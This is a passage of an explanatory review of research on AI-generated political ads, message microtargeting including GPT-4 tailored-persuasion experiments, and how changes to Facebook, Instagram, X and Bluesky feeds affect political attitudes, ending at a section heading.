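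Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, and 90% of the adverts came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The spending was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections, which was therefore below about $63,000. The total covers spending on promoting the adverts, not on AI. An advert could count as AI-generated even if AI made only one background image.

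These totals cannot show whether the adverts won votes, even when compared with election results, because campaigns spend most where they expect a close race. Suppose a party would win 47% of the vote in one district without adverts and 60% in another. It advertises only in the first, gains 1 point, and loses with 48%. Comparing the two districts would suggest that the adverts had reduced the party's vote share by 12 points.

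Campaigns also spend in response to their opponents. In early October, Democrats narrowed the Republican lead in advertising for Senate races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). If both parties advertise more in the same races, each can win votes without changing the final margin.

The bias can also make adverts look more effective than they are. In Switzerland, Capozzi found that referendums with a larger share of advertising on the Yes side were more likely to pass, with a correlation of 0.39. But popular proposals may attract more money for the Yes campaign and would be more likely to pass anyway. Advertising for the No side had no clear link to the result.

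The effect of using AI to make adverts also depends on what the campaign would have run instead. If it would have spent the same money on conventional adverts, AI matters only to the extent that its adverts work better or cost less to make. Cheaper production could help even if the adverts are no more persuasive, because the campaign can test more versions or pay to show them more often. To measure the difference, a campaign could randomly assign voters to see AI-generated adverts, conventional ones or none, with the same promotion budget for each kind. Detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the vote would again take millions of people.

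## Does fitting the message to the person make it more persuasive?

Sometimes it does, but the gain is usually small, and a strong message written for everyone is hard to beat. Tailoring can help only if different messages persuade different people and the data predict which message will work on whom. For example, a campaign for a carbon tax might have one leaflet about clean air and another about tax rebates. If each leaflet persuades parents and childless people equally well, knowing who has children doesn't help the campaign choose which leaflet to send.

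People's responses to political messages often vary less than campaigners expect. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite several studies in which political messages had broadly similar effects on people of different backgrounds. In one of them, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) drew on 59 experiments and found that political adverts had small effects whoever was watching.

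### How much tailoring can add

Suppose a campaign has k messages that work equally well on average. Each message moves some people more than others. These individual differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s, and they are independent from one message to the next. The campaign predicts how each person will respond to each message, then sends the one with the highest prediction. Compared with sending everybody the same message, the average gain is

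gain = r × s × m(k)

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and the true differences, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. The last term, m(k), is the expected maximum of k random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.564 for two messages and 1.163 for five.

If s is 1 percentage point and r is 0.22, five messages give a gain of

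0.22 × 1 × 1.163 = 0.26 percentage points,

or about one extra person persuaded for every 390 who get a message. Perfect predictions would raise the gain to 1.16 points. The value of s is invented, and doubling it would double both figures.

Writing more messages helps surprisingly little. With 1,000 messages, m(k) is about 3.24 and the gain is 0.71 points, less than three times the gain from five. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes a method that can produce this many versions by splitting a message into components and changing each one to suit the individual. But a thousand versions of one argument will probably differ less in their effects than five separate arguments would. The campaign would also need data on how people respond to each version.

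The formula also assumes that all the messages work equally well on average. With only two such messages and the same s and r, tailoring adds 0.12 points. If one message is a full point better on average, tailoring adds almost nothing, because the weaker message is the predicted better choice for fewer than one person in a thousand. A campaign that has found one excellent message therefore has little to gain from tailoring, which improves much less on the best single message than on an average one.

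The 0.22 comes from research on how well people's online behaviour predicts their personality, and it overstates how well that behaviour predicts their response to a message. Suppose Facebook likes predict extraversion with a correlation of 0.22, and extraversion has a correlation of 0.3 with how much better a person responds to a lively advert. If the likes carry no other information about the response, they predict it with a correlation of 0.22 × 0.3 = 0.066. The gain from five messages then falls to 0.08 points.

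A campaign can avoid this loss by predicting the response directly. Jacobs-Harukawa did this by training his advert-targeting model on people's candidate preferences, so that he would not need a theory about which personalities respond to which adverts.

### The dispute over personality

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel drew attention to personality prediction in 2013 with a study of the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which about 85% of the time. It predicted personality less accurately, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 between its predictions and volunteers' questionnaire scores.

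Later reviews found similar figures. In *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, the correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits* put the average for Facebook data at 0.34 and described this accuracy as moderate at best. A correlation of 0.34 means that the predictions explain about 12% of the variation (0.34 squared).

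Matz, Kosinski and colleagues then tested whether such predictions could help sell products. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) reports three field experiments on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers used likes to find audiences that were probably high or low in extraversion or openness to experience, and wrote adverts to suit each. Adverts that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These increases are relative, and few people buy anything after seeing an advert. If 10 in every 100,000 viewers would have bought the product without the matching, a 50% increase adds five buyers.

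Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that divergent delivery might have led the matched adverts to reach people who were more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results.

The reply is partly convincing. In two of the experiments, both kinds of audience got both kinds of advert, so the results cannot be due to one advert or one audience being better. The delivery system could still have produced the same pattern by finding better prospects specifically when the advert and the audience matched, because it predicts how each person will react to each advert.

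The strongest evidence against psychological targeting comes from *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026), which combined 41 studies from marketing, psychology and computer science. The researchers found that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality (a correlation of 0.22) and that messages tailored to personality have negligible effects on behaviour. When they controlled for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the effect of the whole process, from digital traces to behaviour, was close to zero.

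Perla and colleagues' estimate of accuracy is less than half the 12% from the earlier review of Facebook data. They attribute most of the variation in reported accuracy to how rigorous the studies were, rather than to the type of model or data. One common way to exaggerate accuracy is to choose a model's settings using the same people later used to test it.

Other meta-analyses are more favourable to tailoring. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) reviewed 53 experiments. According to Randhawa's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*, the review found a small benefit and no evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect over those that don't. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues) pooled 702 tests of messages matched to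 people's motives, such as their goals and values, and found that matched messages were more persuasive on average.

These reviews address a different question from the one Perla and colleagues studied. An experimenter can ask people about their values before matching messages to them, so prediction errors don't weaken the match. Many experiments also measure attitudes or intentions, which participants can change without giving anything up, whereas Perla and colleagues' conclusion about tailored messages concerns behaviour. And a "personalised" advert may show a product the person has been looking at, which changes the offer as well as the wording. It is quite possible that messages work better when they fit people's motives but that Facebook likes predict those motives too poorly to be of much use.

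### Choosing among political adverts

The best evidence for tailoring in politics comes from *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023). It tested which adverts worked on whom, without predicting anyone's personality, and then used the results to choose adverts for new people. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people took part in online experiments in 2022 about either an immigration bill (the US Citizenship Act of 2021) or a universal basic income. Some read only basic information about the policy, while the rest each watched one of many video adverts. The researchers trained a model on the responses.

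They then recruited more than 5,000 new people. Each person saw either the advert that had done best overall, a random advert, or one the model chose using one to four of their personal characteristics. Choosing by a single characteristic, such as party, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advert. For example, if the best advert raised support by 3 percentage points, the tailored ones would raise it by about 5. Using more characteristics brought no further benefit.

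This gain is much larger than the one in the worked example above. Either people's responses to these adverts differed by more than a point or so, or party predicted those responses better than likes predict personality. The gain also varied considerably between the two policies. According to *Political micro targeting*, a summary of the research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, tailored adverts about immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single advert. The gains were smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

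Extra characteristics may add little partly because they overlap. Once a campaign knows that someone is a Republican, it can already guess a good deal about their ideology. Extra characteristics also spread the training data thinly. If a campaign tests 30 adverts on 23,000 people, about 770 people see each advert. Splitting them by party leaves about 385 in each group, and splitting them again by gender and three age bands leaves about 64, which is far too few to tell which advert works best on young Republican women.

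A shop sees who buys, so it can keep collecting data until this problem goes away. But David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that campaigns rarely get reliable information about whether a voter has changed their mind. Tailoring therefore achieved the 70% figure with unusually good data, on people who had agreed to watch the adverts.

### Messages written by AI

Tappin and colleagues chose among finished adverts. A language model can write a new message for each person at almost no cost, but it usually has to use what it has learned about people in general to predict what will persuade that person.

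Hackenburg and Margetts tested how well GPT-4 could do this in July 2023. Their 8,587 American participants gave ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read an argument of about 200 words for one of four policy positions. GPT-4 had tailored some of the arguments to between one and nine of the reader's attributes and others to attributes the reader did not have. It had written the generic arguments without any personal data. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support, compared with a control group that read nothing:

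| Issue | Tailored correctly | Generic | Tailored to wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than generic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). That P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to 0.8 points, so a large advantage for tailoring is unlikely, but a gain of a quarter of a point is possible. Each additional attribute given to GPT-4 added an estimated 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance.

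Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments may depend on the issue rather than the reader. GPT-4 may have represented particular groups' beliefs inaccurately. Or its training may have led it to write as if each group had a single typical opinion, which would have made its tailored messages seem stereotyped. Readers of tailored messages were 3 points more likely to think that an AI had written them.

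Tailoring messages to the person made no clear difference in two experiments that Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran in May 2024, although they had expected tailored messages to do better than generic ones (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). One experiment had 1,862 participants and covered immigration. The other had 1,819 and covered teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points in every version.

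Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, but would have needed about 60 times as many people to detect the 0.26 points in the worked example. They also analysed GPT-4's messages and found that the tailored ones made largely the same arguments as the generic ones but presented them differently. Their experiments therefore tested whether it helps to present an argument differently to different people. Tappin and colleagues' model could choose an entirely different advert, which may be one reason it did better.

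A debate experiment has become the most cited evidence that AI benefits from personal data. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, arguing for a side that the researchers chose at random. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Afterwards the researchers measured whether participants agreed more with their opponent, and compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data:

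| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people would end up agreeing with a human opponent, an 81.2% increase in the odds would raise that to 44%.

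The 81.2% combines the effect of facing GPT-4 with the effect of the data. The effect of the data alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which reported a calculation error. In the corrected results, GPT-4 with the data had 48.7% higher odds than GPT-4 without it, but the interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6% and the P value was 0.07. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison cannot establish that personalisation helped.

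The best estimate is still a sizeable gain, and the correction does not show that the personal data were useless. But a month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) repeated the stronger claim, describing the 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. On that basis, its researchers planned to personalise every persuasive text in their experiment, which leaves no generic text for comparison.

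Larger studies have found little benefit. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which had about 77,000 participants, personalisation had a small effect compared with the effects of changing a model's size, training and instructions. Most of the experiments above were American, and party may be a less useful guide to opinion in countries with many parties. *AI meets politics* (2026) studies the question in 15 countries, using AI-written messages targeted by political orientation, age or personality.

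### What separates the positive results from the nulls

Whether tailoring seems to work depends largely on what researchers compare the tailored message with. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, a generic message about NATO was more effective than messages GPT-4 had tailored, whether to the right attributes or the wrong ones. But messages tailored to the right attributes were almost six times as effective as those tailored to the wrong ones, so without the generic message for comparison, the experiment would have made microtargeting look very effective.

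*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which reports four studies of political adverts and personality, makes a comparison of this kind. Its researchers estimated that moving from a typical mismatch between advert and reader to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. They counted someone as persuaded if that person rated the advert above the midpoint of a five-point scale of persuasiveness. People can find an advert persuasive because they already agree with it, so this does not mean that 2,490 people would change their minds. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, adds that the ratings varied far more between adverts, and between people, than with the quality of the match, so a campaign would gain more by finding a better advert than by improving the match.

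In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) describe the persuasive advantage of tailored messages as well established. They found that a warning did not remove it. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports seven experiments in which ChatGPT's messages influenced attitudes and intentions more when they matched people's psychological profiles. The topics included consumer products, politics and health.

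However, ratings and intentions can be poor guides to behaviour. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had language models write adverts for a newspaper article and ran them on Meta's platforms in the UK. They tailored the adverts to women, men, young adults or older adults by changing the tone, adding themes or emphasising different parts of the article. None of these approaches significantly increased engagement over a generic advert, and some reduced it. When older adults were asked which version would appeal to people their age, they favoured the only one that had significantly reduced engagement in that group.

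This experiment has the same weakness as the one by Matz and colleagues, because Meta chose who saw each advert. In this experiment, tailoring an advert's wording to a group could also shift delivery towards that group by up to 8%, even with no targeting instructions.

The benefit of tailoring also depends on how good the generic message is. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that people liked AI-written and human-written adverts about equally when both suited their personality. When both used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what other people do, people preferred the AI's adverts 59.1% of the time. The study compared AI with human writers, so it does not measure the benefit of tailoring, but it suggests that AI is raising the standard that a tailored message has to beat.

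Tailoring a message with wrong data can make it less persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, each with about 650 Americans, who could keep a 10-cent bonus or share it among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short post that was generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to the opposite kind of person. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest.

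In both experiments, readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts as no more persuasive than its generic ones when they were tailored to the right person, and less persuasive when they were tailored to the wrong one. A charity going by these ratings would do best to use the generic posts, because tailoring could only make them less persuasive. Ratings of the human-written posts did not drop when they were tailored to the wrong person, perhaps because the writers had tailored them less heavily. Real data about a person would rarely be wrong about everything, so the drop should be smaller in practice.

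The donation results were more encouraging. Correct tailoring brought no significant gain over generic posts in the first experiment, but in the second it raised the average donation from 11.1% of the bonus to 13.7%, an increase of about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts but had new human-written ones, and this time the writers were addressing people like themselves and competing for a prize. These writers may have been better at tailoring, but the gain did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, so this is only a guess.

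Everything so far concerns fairly stable facts about a person. A system could also adapt to the situation. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that replies to hateful posts can work better when they take the context into account. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot people's heart rate and pupil size while it argued with them. Each of the 24 participants had four conversations through a virtual-reality headset, and the chatbot received the signals in two of them.

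Before participants knew about the signals, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had them and 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations, participants' opinions on a seven-point scale moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

These effects are large, but the sample was tiny, and along with the signals the chatbot received instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. With the signals and instructions, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. Participants may have responded to the chatbot's more assertive style rather than to its use of their signals. Researchers could test this by keeping the instructions the same and giving the chatbot another person's heartbeat data.

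## Does changing the feed change what people believe?

Changing a feed can change political opinions, but most experiments have found small effects or none. Taking a ranking algorithm away from people who have used it for years has had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Researchers have found effects when they gave an algorithm to people who had been avoiding it, moved hostile posts up or down, or paid people to watch new accounts.

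### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Besides removing political adverts, the 2020 partnership between Meta and outside academics tested several changes to the posts in people's feeds. The three best-known tests each lasted three months around the presidential election and included only volunteers.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes replacing the usual ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Volunteers with the chronological feed used the platforms less. They spent 37% more time each day than the average American user, compared with 73% more for those who kept the algorithm, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by a New York University research centre.

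The chronological feed also changed what people saw. On Facebook, political content increased by 15%. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that content from untrustworthy sources increased by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The researchers still detected no change in affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge of the news or turnout.

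In a second experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the same team removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. This reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, although such content made up only 2.6% of feeds on average, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. These people saw much less political news and knew less about current events afterwards, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

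*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular theory that social media are echo chambers, where people hear mostly from their own side. For the median American user, about half of what appeared on Facebook came from friends, pages and groups with similar politics, and 15% came from the other side. The researchers moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half of 23,377 users. The average share of such posts in those feeds fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from politically mixed sources made up the rest of the difference.

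The researchers had chosen eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and views about election misconduct. None of them changed significantly, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. But they had planned the experiment to detect changes in vote choice of about 1.6 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed an effect big enough to decide a close state.

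The treatment was also milder than it sounds. On a typical day, people in the treatment group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources instead of 143. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw, so perhaps three or four of the 51 missing posts were about politics. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained.

In Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academics, suggested other reasons for the null results. Three months may have been too short to show an effect, the platforms had already been around for many years, and people also get political information elsewhere.

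A later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), describes an experiment that cut content from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70%. The reduction had no measurable effect on attitudes either. The average user saw little of this content to begin with, and a small group saw most of it. The average effect across all participants may therefore be a poor measure of the effect on the people with the most misinformation in their feeds.

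### Meta's emergency changes

Immediately after the election on 3 November 2020, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking to push down news from untrustworthy sources. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the changes altered the control group's feed partway through the chronological-feed experiment, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. In a separate Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment.

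Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and had been in force throughout the experiment. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have had

1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32 times

as much untrustworthy content, and the gap would have been about 22%. The changes began almost six weeks into the experiment, so on these assumptions the true figure for Facebook's ordinary algorithm lies between 22% and 41%. This is only a rough guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge in false claims after the election could have hidden part of the changes' effect.

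The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time and that their overall conclusions still stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

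The criticism mainly weakens claims about exposure, such as the argument that Facebook's normal ranking protected people from misinformation. The null results on attitudes still hold for these volunteers, but the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic one that contained unusually little misinformation. In the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, both groups had algorithmic feeds, so the emergency changes probably affected both and left less misinformation for the researchers to remove.

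The argument has since turned to Meta's influence over the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) deny that academics on the project gave the company control over how they coded their variables. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues did use a Facebook model to classify users as liberal or conservative, but the lead academics had the final say on the analysis.

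Even if Meta's involvement did not harm the results, they are old. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, under pressure from TikTok, so the 2020 experiment did not test the Instagram that people use today.

### Leaving the platform

In another of the partnership's experiments, Allcott and colleagues (2024) recruited about 35,000 users and randomly assigned some of them to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Affective polarization hardly changed. Leaving Facebook may have reduced Trump's margin in participants' self-reported votes, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

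An earlier 2018 experiment found that leaving Facebook for a month reduced political polarization. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar test during the 2022 French presidential election and combines the results with those of previous studies. On average, people who left Facebook were slightly happier, by 0.05 standard deviations, but knew less about the news. Taking away a platform therefore removes useful information along with any harmful influence, just as removing reshares did.

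### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments removed features that people already had in their feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed. When the experiment began in July 2023, 76% of the participants used X's algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. Around 85% said they mostly or always did.

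This produced two experiments. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithm with those who stayed. They made the opposite comparison among about 3,760 people who had been using the algorithm. The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for switching the algorithm on:

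| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |

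None of the effects of switching the algorithm off was statistically significant. The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Partisanship and affective polarization did not change detectably in either experiment.

When the algorithm was switched off, the index moved 0.02 standard deviations in a conservative direction, whereas a full reversal of the algorithm's effect would have moved it about 0.12 in a liberal direction. The P value of 0.453 implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a full reversal.

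The researchers think this happened because the algorithm changes whom people follow. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in either feed. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

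This could explain why switching Facebook users to a chronological feed in 2020 had no detectable effect on their attitudes. If so, a legal right to a feed without profiling, such as the one in European law, might do little to change existing users' opinions.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the algorithm shifted feeds only modestly towards conservative content. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in participants' feeds, and conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were about twice as common in both. The change in opinion appeared to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but for them the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts only from 52.4% to 54.2%.

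Other differences between the feeds were larger. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Hearing about Trump's legal troubles from activists instead of reporters might change opinions more than a small change in the balance of left and right. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it cannot show which mattered.

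The people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than the others, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but traits such as a desire for control could affect both a person's choice of feed and their response to a new one.

The Meta and X experiments also measured different things. Many of Meta's outcomes measured the gap between the two sides, while Gauthier and colleagues' index measured whether people had moved left or right. If everyone moves two points to the right, the gap stays the same. Both teams measured affective polarization, and neither found an effect on it.

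The size of the effect on opinions is uncertain too. With about 1,200 people, the switch-on test could reliably detect only effects of around 0.12 standard deviations or more. Statistically significant estimates so close to that limit tend to be too high. The experiment also covered one platform during one summer, a year before Elon Musk, X's owner, endorsed Trump. X has changed its ranking several times since.

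The results also do not show that X designed its algorithm to favour conservatives. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argued that the algorithm promotes engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative in this case. Earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm already prioritised right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. This fits his argument, though it does not rule out later changes that reflected Musk's preferences.

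### Moving hostile posts up and down

Nyhan and colleagues moved all posts from a person's own side down the feed, including non-political ones such as holiday photos. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment on X that used a browser extension to move only posts hostile to the other party or to democracy. This narrower change had more effect on how people felt about the other side.

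The researchers measured people's feelings on a thermometer scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Moving hostile posts down the feed reduced polarization by about 2 points. Moving such posts up for some people had the opposite effect, as The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues had avoided increasing people's exposure to like-minded content, so they could not test whether more of it would have done harm.

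Ten days is a short time, and the effect might have faded. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative ranking systems for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension altered the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The team chose two of the systems themselves and selected the others through a competition:

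| Ranking system | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
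| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model thought supporters of both parties would value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added articles from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Taken together, the five reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, because people felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. American affective polarization has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so a 1.5-point drop would reverse roughly two and a half years of the increase. There was no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people who got extra news.

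The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and with that many, one could easily pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. All five estimates pointed the same way, but this adds less support than five independent comparisons would, because the researchers compared every system with the same control group. If that group happened to become more polarized, all five systems would seem to reduce polarization. Responses also fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

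However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their browsing on phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's ranking, partly because creators and politicians would then have a reason to post more constructive material, but they could not test this.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly when the system added news or challenged stereotypes. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X is evidence that not every change to a platform's own ranking reduces the time people spend there, though it doesn't show that they enjoyed the extra time.

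Another team built its own feeds on Bluesky. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used one of three feeds for eight weeks during the 2024 campaign. One feed ranked posts by engagement, as the major platforms do. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that a more diverse feed reduced the toxic content people saw without making Bluesky less enjoyable. On X, too, ranking that drew less on hostility did not have to make the platform less appealing.

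### Following new accounts

If algorithms influence opinions by changing whom people follow, following new accounts should itself change opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* reports a direct test with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. From August to December 2024, the researchers encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Some of these creators posted mainly about politics, and others mainly about subjects such as food or fashion, with an occasional video on a policy issue. A comparison group followed creators who almost never mentioned politics.

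Recommendations alone had little effect on what people watched, so the main results concern people who could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes. The quizzes covered the creators' non-political videos, so participants had to follow those videos closely but gained nothing by agreeing with the politics. On average they watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator, or about 55 to 75 in all.

Around election time, people who followed progressive creators, whether mainly political or mainly non-political, held more liberal views on policy than the comparison group, by about 0.1 standard deviations. Those who followed the mainly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Turnout did not change. The mainly non-political creators had a similar overall effect with far fewer political videos, and their followers rated them as more trustworthy.

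Part of the gap arose because the comparison group became more conservative. The quizzes had increased people's total social media use by about 10%, and the researchers suspect that this exposed a fairly liberal group to more right-leaning content. This explanation fits the results from X, but they did not test it separately. When participants divided donations between causes in January, those who had followed progressive creators gave to liberal causes over conservative ones about 10 percentage points more often than people in either control group, including the one that had been given no creators to follow.

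This result supports the idea that following new creators can change people's opinions, but paying people to watch dozens of videos is a much stronger push than an algorithm's suggestion. It also doesn't show how often algorithms lead people to creators who change their minds rather than ones they already agree with.

### Size, persistence and direction

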